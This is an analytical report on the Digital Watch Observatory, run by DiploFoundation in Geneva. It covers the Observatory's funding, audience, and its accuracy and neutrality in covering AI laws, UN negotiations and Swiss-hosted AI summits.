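# The Digital Watch Observatory and its coverage of AI governance

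## What the Observatory is and whom it serves

The Digital Watch Observatory (dig.watch) is a free website that follows digital policy, meaning the public rules and negotiations about the internet, data, AI and other digital technologies. It opened in Geneva in September 2015. DiploFoundation (Diplo), a non-profit organisation that trains diplomats, operates it for the Geneva Internet Platform (GIP), an initiative of the Swiss government.

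At the start of June 2026, the Digital Watch home page led with short news items on a German draft law that would widen the cyber defence powers of federal authorities, NATO's new partnerships with Microsoft and two security firms, and a UN laboratory for AI governance in Valencia. Longer articles of analysis came next, then the latest weekly and monthly newsletters. The site also has a reference library. It has a page for each policy topic, pages for organisations and countries, a collection of laws and strategies, a calendar of events, and pages for what the Observatory calls processes, meaning continuing negotiations or reviews such as a UN working group. The home page's box for the featured process was out of date. It still described a UN review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS), a pair of summits held in 2003 and 2005, as due to end in December 2025.

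Besides the website, the service includes Diplo's reports on sessions at international conferences, now written with the help of its own AI tools, and its briefings for diplomats in Geneva.

### The Swiss offices, the platform and the foundation

The Swiss foreign ministry, the Federal Office of Communications, and the Republic and Canton of Geneva support the GIP, according to *DiploFoundation*, Digital Watch's profile of its own operator. The platform dates from 2014. It holds events and training in Geneva, and the Observatory is its online part. Diplo runs both the Geneva activities and the Observatory.

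The governments of Malta and Switzerland founded Diplo in 2002. Its stated mission is to give small and developing countries more say over what happens to them, and it has offices in Malta, Geneva, Belgrade and Washington. Jovan Kurbalija is executive director of Diplo and head of the GIP, which Diplo operates. Diplo's board has also had close ties to the Swiss state. In 2023 its vice-president was Jürg Lauber, then Switzerland's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, according to DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2023* (2024). A year later the chairman was Bernardino Regazzoni, a retired Swiss ambassador.

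Thomas Schneider of the Swiss Federal Office of Communications told a session of the Internet Governance Forum (2015), the UN's annual meeting on internet policy, that the foreign ministry and his own department funded the platform. He added that Switzerland did not mean to use it to lobby for Swiss positions. Tereza Horejsova, who presented the project for Diplo, told the same audience that the Swiss had never discussed with Diplo how it presented information. Because both had an interest in saying so, the Observatory's claim to be neutral needs checking against what it publishes.

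The current cost of the Observatory is not public. DiploFoundation's *Annual Report 2024* (2025) gives the whole foundation's income as €3.15 million, up from €2.86 million in 2023, with a surplus of about €96,000. The accounts have a single line for income, so a reader cannot work out the Swiss share or what the website costs to run. Other funders support Diplo's other work. In 2024 the European Union co-financed a project for civil society groups, the Ford Foundation supported similar work, Malta paid for scholarships, and the US mission in Geneva backed a training series that ended in June.

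According to its About page, Digital Watch has a team of more than 30 digital policy experts from around the world. Diplo's annual report for 2023 listed 39 outside contributors, called Digital Watch Knowledge Fellows, among them a director of an Indian internet organisation, a researcher at an economic institute in Taiwan and a case officer at the Oversight Board, which reviews content decisions by Meta. For 2024 Diplo reported six fellows and gave no reason for the drop. Diplo itself had 51 staff in both years, including seven managers whom the 2023 report counts separately. The Observatory therefore still has more than 30 experts only if Diplo's employees are counted, and many of them are designers, programmers and course administrators. The number of news updates fell less sharply than the number of fellows, from over 3,500 in 2023 to over 3,000 in 2024.

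### Why Geneva, and why a single website

Schneider traced the idea to a UN telecommunications conference in 2012, which ended in a clash between many industrialised countries and a large group of others. Swiss officials thought that much of the quarrel came from fear, rumour and little knowledge of the facts. Switzerland hosted many of the institutions where such arguments take place, and the officials saw that it could offer a service.

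Geneva hosts so many of these meetings because many of the organisations that call them are based there, including the International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for telecommunications, and the World Trade Organization. Each took up the internet as it reached its own field, and each has its own members, timetable and vocabulary. Schneider complained that people in these institutions talked mostly to colleagues in their own. The Geneva Digital Atlas, the GIP's catalogue of the city's digital policy bodies, covered almost 40 of them in 2020, according to Digital Watch's *Launch of the Geneva Digital Atlas*, and 46 in 2023.

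A large country can send a different diplomat to each meeting, but a small mission may have one person covering digital policy along with many other subjects. Horejsova told the forum about a diplomat, new to Geneva and responsible for cybersecurity, who had come to the GIP and asked where she could find the treaties to study, the events to attend and a basic outline of the subject in one place. Horejsova said that no such place existed and that the Observatory was an attempt to create one.

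The difficulty persists, and AI has added to it. The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, a UN forum open to all member states, was scheduled for 6 and 7 July 2026 in Geneva. The yearly WSIS Forum ran from 6 to 10 July, and the AI for Good summit followed the Dialogue in the same week, according to Digital Watch's *ITU to host AI for Good Global Summit in Geneva*. Digital Watch's *AI for Good Global Summit 2026 puts Geneva at centre* reports that the previous year's AI for Good and WSIS events drew more than 11,000 people from 169 countries. A delegate with no colleagues could attend only one meeting at a time and had to read about the others afterwards.

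The platform serves Swiss interests as well as small missions. Diplo's 2023 report also credits the GIP with strengthening Geneva's role in digital policymaking and advancing Swiss foreign policy priorities. The two aims are mostly compatible, since Geneva is a better host if small states can keep up with the work there. But the Swiss aim explains why the site leans towards promoting Geneva. In 2023, Diplo promoted the Atlas with video messages from the heads of more than 20 of the organisations in it, which is closer to publicity for the city than to monitoring.

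### From the launch inventory to the present site

Diplo and the GIP launched the Observatory on 28 September 2015 with the Internet Society, a non-profit that promotes an open internet and houses the body that writes many of the internet's technical standards. In its press release, the Internet Society (2015) listed 42 issues, 158 organisations, 335 policy instruments such as treaties, and 291 events, with 1,638 cross-links among them. The page on multilingualism, for example, offered an explanation, the latest news, and links to the relevant organisations and documents. Each organisation's page linked back to every issue it handled.

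Today's home page advertises more than 50 issues and more than 500 actors. The number of actors has grown, but it is hard to tell by how much, because the site now lists countries as well as organisations under "policy players", while the 2015 figure covered organisations and similar entities. The library has also grown. Diplo counted over 1,800 resources in 2023, though these include national strategies and other documents that may not have qualified as "instruments" at the launch. The number of topics has barely changed. The site's menu listed 43 in 2025, one more than in 2015, and Diplo's annual report for 2023 gives "over 40". The home page's figure of 50 probably includes the pages on particular technologies, which are not in the topic list.

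The Internet Society joined because its members found internet governance overwhelming. Wentworth (2015), in *Launch of GIP Digital Watch Provides New Education Resources On Internet Governance*, wrote that over 75% of participants in a survey by the society thought it very important to simplify the issues so that more people could understand them. The society's local chapters were to supply regional news. In November 2015 the partners invited applications for assistant curators, who had to be members of the society, promise unbiased reporting, submit sample updates and take an online course. The first group was due to start in May 2016, and a second call went out in March 2017.

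The latest evidence of the partnership is a page of the Geneva Internet Platform that still lists the Internet Society as a partner and whose last news item is the 2017 call. The About page does not mention the society, and in 2025 the site's footer credited only the Swiss Confederation and the Canton of Geneva as supporters. Diplo's reports for 2023 and 2024 describe the society as an organisation whose young fellows take Diplo's courses. The society is almost certainly no longer a partner in the Observatory, although neither side seems to have announced an end to the partnership.

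### The seven baskets

The Observatory files its topics under seven broad headings, which it calls baskets. In the 2025 menu the 43 topics fell out as follows.

| Basket | Topics | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 4 | Telecommunications infrastructure, net neutrality |
| Cybersecurity | 7 | Cybercrime, encryption, child safety online |
| Human rights | 8 | Privacy and data protection, freedom of expression |
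| Legal and regulatory | 7 | Jurisdiction, intellectual property, liability of intermediaries |
| Economic | 6 | Digital trade, taxation, future of work |
| Development | 5 | Digital access, inclusive finance, e-waste |
| Sociocultural | 6 | Content policy, multilingualism, digital identities |

The scheme is much older than the website. According to the About page, Kurbalija first drew it up in 1997, then used it in a textbook, *An Introduction to Internet Governance*, and in Diplo's courses. (The history on the Atlas page also gives 1997 in its text, but 2000 in its timeline.) Diplo says the UN Commission on Science and Technology for Development later adopted it for a report that mapped international public policy issues about the internet. Others have used it too. *Internet Governance in International Geneva* (2020), a study of the city's institutions, includes the GIP's mapping of issues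 as an annex.

Because the scheme is fixed, a diplomat who learned it in one of Diplo's courses can find things on the site at once. But one dispute may belong in several baskets. A law ordering platforms to remove terrorist videos concerns violent extremism (cybersecurity), freedom of expression (human rights), the liability of intermediaries (legal) and content policy (sociocultural). Diplo concedes that many of the areas overlap and uses cross-links to connect them. AI fits the scheme worst, since it is relevant to nearly every heading but isn't listed under any of them. The Observatory has given it its own page among the technologies, and in 2023 Diplo added a section on AI to every topic page.

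### Who reads it

The GIP built the service for people who work on internet governance, "especially diplomats", and for communities in developing countries. Horejsova defended this narrow aim in 2015, when several other organisations, including the European Commission, were also building observatories. She argued that a diplomat in Geneva approaches the subject differently from a Google employee or a civil society activist.

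The actual readership is far larger than Geneva's diplomatic corps. Diplo reports 262,238 active users of dig.watch in 2022, 451,213 in 2023 and 798,000 in 2024. That is growth of 72% and then 77%, but Diplo's own percentages differ. Its 2023 report lists the increase as 58.11% in one place and 90% in another. The first figure is roughly the 2022 total divided by the 2023 total, which is not a growth rate. The 2024 report lists 57% under both tables, but that figure is correct only for Diplo's main website. The user totals may well be sound, but the percentages are unreliable as measures of dig.watch's growth.

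We also can't tell from the totals how many people rely on the site. It had 1.1 million page views in 2023, or between two and three per user for the year. This is typical of a site that many people reach once through a search engine, and Diplo did work on its search rankings that year. The users include the regular readers in missions and ministries for whom the GIP built the site, but Diplo publishes no breakdown of users by profession or country.

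Diplo also lets anyone copy and share the Observatory's texts with credit under a Creative Commons licence (CC BY-NC-ND 4.0), provided the use is non-commercial and they don't distribute altered versions. A ministry can pass a page around its embassies, but it would need permission to publish a translation, which counts as an adaptation. These terms are slightly at odds with what Constance Bommelaer of the Internet Society hoped for in 2015, when she expected advocacy groups to take the Observatory's factual material and "tweak" it for their own purposes. Such groups can still use the facts, which no licence restricts, but they need permission to publish reworked versions of the texts.

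### What became of the monthly briefings

From the start, the GIP also held a briefing on the month's events on the last Tuesday of each month, free to anyone who registered. According to Geneva Internet Platform's *Briefings*, the usual hour consisted of twenty minutes on global developments, twenty for questions, and twenty for reports from local groups around the world who followed the session together. The series reached at least number 86, which was held on 28 June 2022 and covered Africa's role in digital policy and whether Google's LaMDA language model had become sentient, according to Geneva Internet Platform's *Africa at the forefront* (2022).

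The About page still advertises these sessions, but the public series appears to have lapsed. Diplo's report for 2023 mentions monthly briefings, though the only regular series it lists date by date is for the Tech Attachés Circle, an informal network of diplomats who cover digital policy at the missions in Geneva. The Circle met for eight briefings in 2023 and eight in 2024, with particular attention to developing countries. Its briefings continue, and eTrade for all's *Tech attache briefing* (2026) announced an invitation-only one for 19 March 2026 about the roles of Geneva institutions in AI governance. Officials from countries without a mission in Geneva, and activists in the old local groups, now have to rely on the website and the newsletters.

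## How it follows AI laws and UN negotiations

The Observatory covers AI policy on four kinds of page, which go out of date at different speeds. A news item reports one event in a few hundred words and stays accurate as a record of its date. An event or process page gathers the dates, rules and reports of one meeting or negotiation, and is most useful in the weeks before and after it. A topic page introduces a subject to newcomers, so it needs rewriting when the law changes. A comparison of national laws needs updating whenever any country in it changes its law. On AI, the news and event pages hold up fairly well, but the topic page and the comparisons contain errors that could embarrass a diplomat who repeated them in a meeting.

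### Where AI sits on the site

Digital Watch classes AI as a technology and places its page outside the seven baskets, under a heading that ranges, in its words, "from internet applications to quantum computing". The page, *Artificial intelligence*, covers subjects from across the baskets, with sections on the economy, security, human rights and ethics, and links to related topics. On labour, it covers the dispute over whether automation destroys more jobs than it creates, the idea of a universal basic income, and the broad agreement that workers will need retraining.

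The page is a decent introduction. It explains machine learning through the example of a program trained on many pictures of cars until it can pick out cars among millions of other images. It devotes a paragraph to each of eight governance initiatives, including the 2019 recommendation on AI by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the UN expert group on autonomous weapons. A section on technical standards names the European and international bodies that write them, which a newcomer to Geneva may well not know.

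The arrangement takes a lot of work to maintain, though. Diplo added an AI section to every topic page in 2023, so one new law may require edits in more than 40 places as well as on the AI page itself.

### The Global Dialogue from first notice to summary

The UN General Assembly created the Global Dialogue on AI Governance in 2025, and its first meeting was in July 2026. Before the meeting, a small diplomatic mission had to find out what would be discussed, who could attend and when registration closed. Afterwards, it had to find out what had resulted.

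In April, Digital Watch Observatory's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting* covered a press briefing by the two co-chairs, Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. It reported that military uses of AI fell outside the mandate, that a new UN scientific panel would present its findings, and that a second meeting would follow in New York in May 2027. It also reported that human rights would probably run through all the themes, though this was not settled because some participants in the consultations wanted a separate theme for them.

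The May notice, Digital Watch Observatory's *United Nations to hold first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva*, added the venue, the co-chairs' invitation letter and the registration deadline of 25 June. It also listed human rights as one of four themes. Comparing the two items shows that the campaign for a separate human rights theme had succeeded, but the May notice didn't mention this.

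The event page was the most practical of the records. As it stood in June, Digital Watch Observatory's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting* set out the themes in full:

- the opportunities and implications of AI, including its social, economic, ethical, cultural and linguistic sides;
- AI divides between countries, with capacity-building, access and digital foundations;
- safe, secure and trustworthy AI, and whether different national approaches can work together;
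- human rights, with transparency, accountability and human oversight.

It also explained that governments and UN agencies could attend, as could companies, academics and civil society groups once they had accreditation, but that nobody could attend in a purely personal capacity. Everyone else could watch on UN Web TV.

None of these pages covered what other participants wanted. The organisers had been consulting since January and had received more than 1,500 written submissions, according to ITU's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026). Governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, while most of the others put safety first. This breakdown would have been useful to anyone drafting a statement for a small state, but ITU published it only on the opening day, so the Observatory can't be blamed for not having it in spring. But the Observatory's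 April item mentioned the consultations without explaining how to contribute.

The session reports were useful because a lone delegate missed half of the thematic discussions. The organisers had scheduled the four themes in pairs, two at the same hour on Monday afternoon and two at the same hour on Tuesday morning. The programme appears on eTrade for all's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page that reproduces the Observatory's event text below a list of 11 session reports, which are almost certainly the Observatory's too. A later section describes how Diplo produces such reports. In late July the event text was still in the future tense, with a registration deadline that had passed a month before, and it did not report the outcome.

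Readers had to go to another website for the outcome. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* links to the co-chairs' summary and reports that more than 3,000 people attended, with delegations from 163 countries, over 60 ministers and more than 1,000 organisations from outside government. It lists the recurring themes, such as the call for developing countries to be able to shape and govern AI as well as use it. It mentions no decision and no disagreement between states. López had spoken of tangible outcomes in April, but readers would have to open the summary itself to judge whether the meeting had produced any.

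CADE, the Civil Society Alliances for Digital Empowerment, is a project to help civil society groups take part in digital policy. It began in Geneva on 31 May 2024 with EU co-funding, according to Forus' *Launch of the Civil Society Alliances for Digital Empowerment project (CADE)* (2024). Stephanie Borg Psaila of Diplo said that her organisation leads and coordinates the project, working with eight others, in a session transcript published by the Digital Watch Observatory, *Enhancing CSO participation in global digital policy processes*. CADE's notice, *Global Dialogue on AI Governance inaugural meeting*, is almost word for word the same as the Observatory's event page, so it can't serve as an independent check on Diplo's coverage. Diplo followed the Dialogue from beginning to end but spread its coverage over at least two websites.

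### National laws in 25 jurisdictions

The Observatory has published two long overviews of national AI law. The first, *Overview of AI policy in 10 jurisdictions*, covers Brazil, Canada, India, Israel, Japan, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and the United Kingdom. Its latest dates suggest it was finished around the end of 2024. Each entry has a summary, a longer account of the strategies and bills, a list of other laws that may affect AI, and a list of sources. Every entry except Saudi Arabia's also quotes or paraphrases an official definition of AI.

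The Canadian entry shows how this works. The summary describes Canada as moving towards regulation through the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, which the government introduced in June 2022 as part of a larger bill, C-27. The main text adds that Canada had no AI-specific regulations with the force of law, and that the parliamentary committee on industry had put its review of the bill on hold until at least February 2025. It then sets out what the act would do:

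- "High-impact" systems would have to comply with existing consumer protection and human rights law, and later regulations would define which systems counted.
- The innovation minister would oversee the act with the help of a commissioner, who would begin with education and later take on enforcement.
- New criminal offences would cover reckless and malicious uses of AI.

In the meantime, a voluntary code for generative AI set out six principles for companies, from accountability to robustness. Under the code, for example, managers label AI-generated content and developers check their training data for harmful biases. The entry quotes the bill's definitions of an AI system, a general-purpose system and a machine-learning model. The bill defines an AI system as one that, "using a model, makes inferences in order to generate output". The related laws are two privacy acts and the Canadian Human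 Rights Act.

The definitions are probably the most useful part for a negotiator, because they show how little countries agree on what they are regulating. A program covered by one country's definition could fall outside another's. Canada's bill based its definition on inference. South Korea's proposed act referred to the electronic implementation of human abilities such as learning and judgement, and a British white paper referred to products that are "adaptable" and "autonomous".

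The overview's sources are weaker than they look, because it draws partly on other surveys and inherits any mistakes in them. The Canadian entry cites two government documents and three such surveys: the global regulatory tracker of the law firm White & Case, a Stanford report on generative AI, and the OECD's policy database. All ten entries cite the Stanford report and the OECD database, and eight cite the White & Case tracker.

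The second overview, Digital Watch Observatory's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, covers 15 countries that the first doesn't: China, Australia, Switzerland, Türkiye, Mexico, Indonesia, Egypt, Malaysia, Nigeria, Kenya, Argentina, Qatar, Pakistan, Vietnam and Russia. Together the two overviews cover 25 jurisdictions, but not the European Union or the United States, which the site covers on other pages.

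The later format is simpler. Each country has a summary and a section on its "AI landscape", with no separate field for definitions and no list of sources. The entries vary greatly in depth. The Chinese entry even describes the spot checks that developers must make on training data, in which they sample at least 4,000 items and at least 96% must be free of illegal or unhealthy content. The Nigerian entry mostly lists regulators and the sectors they supervise.

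### What had gone out of date

The AI topic page was badly out of date in March 2026.

| Subject | Topic page in March 2026 | Actual position |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Under negotiation between the EU institutions | In force since August 2024 |
| Council of Europe convention on AI | A committee is working on the text | Open for signature since September 2024 |
| Global Digital Compact, a UN agreement on digital cooperation | A proposal in a 2021 report | Adopted by the UN General Assembly in September 2024 |
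| Global Partnership on AI | Launched in June 2022 | Launched in June 2020 |

Most of these errors are due to the page's age. Its introduction describes ChatGPT as a sensation of "the last few months", and the newest law on its list is a Chinese measure from the summer of 2023. Someone updated the map of national strategies in March 2024, before the AI Act became law, but evidently didn't update the text. The date for the Global Partnership, however, was already wrong when Diplo published it. Diplo may have rewritten the page after March 2026.

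Other parts of the site described the AI Act correctly. In April 2026, Digital Watch's home page directed readers to an analysis of how the EU was implementing the Act for general-purpose models. But many users probably reach the topic page from a search engine, and they have no reason to suspect that the home page contradicts it.

In April 2026, the Digital Watch Observatory published *Global AI governance and emerging regulatory approaches*, which compares the EU, the United States, China and the UN to judge whether AI rules are converging or fragmenting. It correctly cites the AI Act as Regulation 2024/1689, but its account of the United States is out of date. It relies on President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which it describes in the present tense as directing federal agencies to set standards and requiring some developers to share safety test results with the government.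 President Trump revoked that order in January 2025, more than a year before the comparison was published. IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker*, a survey by an association of privacy professionals, lists the revocation and links to the White House text. It also lists two later orders that the comparison omits: the one that replaced Biden's, which aims to remove barriers to AI development, and a December 2025 order against state AI laws.

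The mistake also weakens the comparison's argument that there is convergence in a shared concern with safety, transparency and accountability. Its evidence for the United States is that US measures "highlight safety testing and risk management", but the safety testing came from the revoked order. The revocation left a voluntary risk framework and the work of existing regulators, so the United States had moved further from the EU than the comparison suggests.

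The section on the UN leaves out the Global Dialogue on AI Governance and its scientific panel, the two UN bodies devoted to AI, although the Observatory was covering both in its news items that same month. The section does describe the Global Digital Compact, a 2024 report by an advisory body and, at some length, a new UN forum on cybersecurity.

The country overviews are also out of date. In May 2026, the Canadian entry in the Digital Watch Observatory's *Overview of AI policy in 10 jurisdictions* still described Bill C-27 as under discussion, although the bill had died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025. The Korean entry treats the country's AI act as a proposal, but South Korea finalised the act in January 2025, according to IAPP's *Global AI Law and Policy Tracker highlights and takeaways*. CADE's *Overview of AI policy in 15 jurisdictions*, which carries the text of the second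 overview, lists Vietnam's law on its digital technology industry as due for adoption in May 2025. IAPP lists that law as adopted, along with a draft AI law from September 2025.

The first overview repeatedly uses the phrase "as of the time of writing", usually without giving a date. The text is mostly accurate as a snapshot of the end of 2024, and a date at the top of each entry would have prevented much of the problem.

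### Two other trackers

Digital Policy Alert, a database run by the St. Gallen Endowment, another Swiss non-profit, is instead organised around single changes in the rules, such as a draft law, a consultation or a fine. It has recorded more than 16,000 of these since 2021, from over 50 jurisdictions. Staff take each one from an official source, put it through a two-step review, and follow it from draft to adoption or removal. The method, categories and workflow are published in *The DPA Activity Tracker Handbook* (Fritz and Giardini, 2025). Anyone can filter and download the data, and every finding in the monthly roundup links to an entry with the government source document.

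Coverage of the AI Act in spring 2026 shows the difference. Buza and Giardini (2026), in *Global Digital Policy Roundup*, report that in March the European Parliament voted for a position that would delay the Act's rules for high-risk systems. Stand-alone systems would have until December 2027 to comply, and systems already subject to product safety law until August 2028. EU governments agreed on similar dates and began negotiating with Parliament. White & Case lists the Act as amended later in 2026. The Observatory's April comparison does not describe the proposed delay and only links to a news item about rights groups who feared that changes to the Act would weaken its protections.

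Digital Policy Alert is less useful to beginners because it lists rule changes without explaining why they matter. The roundup also draws on the G20 countries, which exclude most of the small states Diplo was founded to help.

IAPP's tracker is closer in form to the Observatory's overviews. The January 2026 edition covers 29 jurisdictions in four columns: AI laws and policies, the responsible authorities, other relevant laws, and the wider context. It marks many of the laws as in force or in draft and links to the texts. Its Canadian entry opens with the failure of the AI and Data Act. It also lists the AI safety institute that Canada opened in November 2024 and a directive on the federal government's own use of automated decisions, neither of which is in the Observatory's entry. But it doesn't explain what the failed act would have done or quote a definition from it. IAPP warns that the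 tracker is not exhaustive and that its accuracy is not guaranteed.

Either tracker is a better starting point than the Observatory's overviews for a lawyer who needs to know what applies today. But six of the Observatory's 25 countries (Switzerland, Mexico, Malaysia, Qatar, Pakistan and Russia) don't appear in IAPP's tracker. A delegate who has to negotiate with those countries can still use the Observatory's old descriptions, keeping their dates in mind.

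## The newsletters and the claim to be neutral

The Observatory publishes a free weekly newsletter and a free monthly one. Each issue shows its date, so readers are less likely to mistake old news for the current position than they are with the country overviews. The newsletters also mix Diplo's opinions with the news, which makes them a good place to check whether the Observatory is neutral.

Digital Watch publishes its weekly newsletter on Fridays. Number 267, *Who gets to pull the plug on frontier AI?* (2026), covered 12 to 19 June. Issues from spring 2026 are about 2,000 to 4,000 words long. Each has a lead article called "Highlight of the week", shorter news items, a round-up headed "Last week in Geneva" and a few links to longer reading.

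Some weeklies also list coming events, but too few for a mission to plan by. Of six issues from May and June 2026 (261 and 263 to 267), two had no list and the others had between one and three entries. The dates also need checking. Weekly 264 gave the launch date of an EU package on technological sovereignty first as 3 July and then as "next Wednesday", which was 3 June, the correct date.

The May 2026 issue of the monthly was number 110. Some issues cover two months, such as number 102, for July and August 2025, and number 106, Digital Watch's *December 2025 and January 2026 in retrospect* (2026). Numbers 109 and 110 also came out in French. Much of the monthly has already appeared in the weekly. Number 110 reprinted two of the weekly's recent lead articles almost word for word, one on a papal letter about AI and one on Xi Jinping's meetings with Donald Trump and Vladimir Putin.

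### A monthly and a weekly in detail

Digital Watch's *Issue 107* (2026) covers February 2026 in roughly 9,000 words. It opens with a survey of the month's news under headings that match the Observatory's baskets, except that "technologies" replaces the legal basket. It then has sections on AI and on child safety, followed by articles on digital sovereignty (a state's control over the technology it depends on), a dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic, and the legal history of the internet. The issue ends with a Geneva round-up and ten suggestions for the 2027 AI summit, and it has no calendar.

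AI and child safety each get about 2,000 words. Nearly half of the AI section concerns content, especially deepfakes and sexual images made with AI. It lists measures by authorities in France, Britain, Ireland, Brazil and Indonesia against Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI. The part headed "safety and security" is shorter than the entry on Grok and has three items: the second International AI Safety Report, a UN discussion of AI and violent extremism, and a delay to EU guidance on high-risk systems.

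Weekly 267 led with the withdrawal of two of Anthropic's models. The company had just launched Claude Fable 5 for general use, together with Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards for selected partners in cyber defence. Days later, a US export-control directive ordered it to cut off access to the models for all foreign nationals, including its own employees. Anthropic said it had to withdraw both models from everyone to be sure of complying. It understood that the government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards, but said the method had exposed only a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find.

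Digital Watch used the case to discuss what evidence a government should need before it switches off a model. If the standard is too low, nobody can rely on access to AI, and if it is too high, a dangerous model may stay in use for too long. The article also pointed out that foreign governments had seen that a decision in Washington could cut off their access to a system overnight. Few of them can afford to build their own, so it suggested their realistic choices were "managed dependence", trusted access and shared regional capacity. This analysis is sensible whoever was right about the safeguards, but almost everything in the article about the directive comes from Anthropic, and it quotes nobody from the US government.

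The shorter items included the G7's principles for protecting children online, a Swiss copyright bill and a new way of cooling servers. The Geneva round-up covered three days of UN exchanges on military AI and the two-day conference that followed. It listed the kinds of participants and the subjects, from nuclear weapons to the role of private companies, but did not give any state's position.

### What counts as AI news

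Digital Watch publishes a short summary of each monthly newsletter. Nine of the ten summaries for issues 98 to 107 mention AI. The exception is issue 99, which covers the first 100 days of the Trump administration, trade tensions and cuts to UN funding. Four of the ten mention chips or the minerals used in them, four mention children's safety online and three mention digital sovereignty. None of these summaries mentions catastrophic risk or alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Two of the four summaries for issues 94 to 97 don't mention AI.

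The summaries are a crude measure because they leave out much of what the issues contain. Issue 106, for example, reported that over 100 British parliamentarians wanted binding rules for the most advanced AI systems, with mandatory testing standards and independent oversight.

AI became more prominent in the weeklies between 2025 and 2026. Digital Watch lists ten titles from mid-2025 (numbers 211 to 220), and AI appears in four of them, including "AGI or bust". It appears in five of the seven titles from numbers 261 to 267. The most capable models also became a regular subject. Each of the six weeklies from May and June 2026 had at least one item on these models or on public bodies that test them. The first of the six, Digital Watch's *Pulling at the threads of AI governance* (2026), reported that Microsoft, Google and xAI would give the US government advanced models for security tests. Later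 issues covered a new AI safety institute in Australia and plans for one in Germany.

Even in these weeklies, the dangers nearly always come from people or institutions. Hackers could misuse a model, a foreign government could cut off access to it, or a few companies could gain too much power. The possibility that an AI system might itself escape human control comes up mainly when Digital Watch sets it aside. In issue 107 it said that existential risk had been the focus in 2023, but that attention had since moved to education, disinformation, jobs and monopoly. In May it praised the papal letter's survey of AI risks, which attributed existential risk more to the owners of AI systems than to a takeover by superintelligence.

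This is partly because the Observatory follows what governments and UN bodies do, and they spent much of this period on deepfakes, chips and children. But the remark about 2023 is a judgement about which risks matter. A delegate who read only the newsletters would hardly learn that many AI researchers still take loss of control seriously.

### Neutral between states

"Neutral" could mean that the Observatory takes no side between states, that it chooses its subjects fairly, or that it doesn't express opinions. Diplo's spring 2026 call for new Knowledge Fellows uses a similar word, "impartial". In the French edition of issue 109, Digital Watch promised impartial information to diplomats, researchers, businesses and civil society, and asked the fellows, who are paid consultants working at least eight hours a week, to keep their pages accurate, complete and impartial.

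The newsletters are largely neutral between states. Issue 107 reports measures by the authorities of more than 30 countries, including Gabon, Cabo Verde and Slovenia as well as the large powers. Its best neutral reporting covers a UN working group on data governance. Some participants wanted data to flow freely across borders so that countries could join global markets, while others wanted developing countries to keep the right to regulate because they have less infrastructure and bargaining power. Digital Watch described both positions, as well as disagreements over collective rights in data and the risks of making systems interoperable, without favouring either side.

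The article on Xi's two meetings in May is similarly even-handed. Digital Watch noted that Xi and Putin had issued a long communiqué and signed more than 20 agreements, while Xi and Trump had issued no joint text. It concluded that China found sensitive subjects such as military AI easier to discuss with Russia than with the United States. It also reported, without comment, that Xi and Putin had criticised states for using AI to preserve their dominance and planned to develop military AI together. An explanation of how those positions fit together might have helped readers.

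Digital Watch's coverage is not always neutral. In February it wrote that the Pentagon had "exiled" Anthropic for refusing to waive its ethical safeguards. It gave the objections of the company and unnamed experts to labelling Anthropic a supply-chain risk, but no legal argument for the government. Its coverage was more balanced by May, when it reported that one appeal judge had called the label a "spectacular overreach" and another had asked whether courts should defer to the defence secretary. In an article on Europe, Digital Watch adopted the European Commission's central claim when it wrote that dependence on foreign technology "increasingly looks like—and is—a vulnerability", though it also questioned whether Europe could deliver what the Commission had proposed.

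### Switzerland and the 2027 summit

The newsletters are least neutral about Switzerland, which helps to fund the Observatory and will host the next global AI summit in Geneva in 2027. In issue 107, Digital Watch offered ten "signposts" for the summit: innovation, governance, subsidiarity, "EspriTech", trust, apprenticeship, humanity, institutions, multilateralism and sovereignty.

Several of these contain real proposals. Under governance, the UN's new scientific panel on AI would learn from the Geneva-based panel on climate change how to bring science into diplomacy. Under multilateralism, international organisations would use AI to trace each contribution to a public consultation and show where it affected the final document. Subsidiarity is the Swiss principle that decisions should be taken as close as possible to the people they concern. Applied to AI, it would mean developing systems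 in the communities whose knowledge they use, so that a few large platforms do not control them all. "EspriTech" is vaguer and refers to drawing on Geneva's thinkers in debates about AI and humanity.

But the signposts praise the host, Switzerland, for "high trust capital", "low-hype" innovation and centuries of experience in building a human-centred society, and do not criticise it. They also advertise Diplo, whose AI research and training are said to support the signposts. Each weekly newsletter from 264 to 267 then invited readers to follow the road to the summit, "a global journey shaping AI's future".

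Digital Watch's coverage of Geneva Cyber Week is an example of promotion presented as reporting. The Swiss foreign ministry hosted the event in May 2026 with the UN's disarmament research institute. In its April issue, Digital Watch predicted that the programme of nearly 90 events would reinforce Geneva's role as a centre for cyber diplomacy. In its weekly of 1 to 8 May, it wrote that the programme had "reinforced" that role, although the event was still going on. It repeated the sentence in the past tense in its May monthly. Digital Watch had therefore written its assessment before the event began.

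The newsletters do report unflattering news about Switzerland. Issue 109 covered a report on Swiss strategy for the summit, based on a round table and more than 50 written contributions. The contributors thought that Switzerland's strength was bringing people together, but that it lacked investment and industrial-scale computing power for AI. They wanted the summit to produce a small set of practical tools that other countries could reuse.

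### Diplo's own opinions

The newsletters don't try to be neutral in the sense of having no opinions. Lead articles often end with a recommendation, and most are unsigned, so readers can't easily tell whether they are reading one person's view or Diplo's. The shorter items are plainer and often put comment under a separate line, "Why does it matter?"

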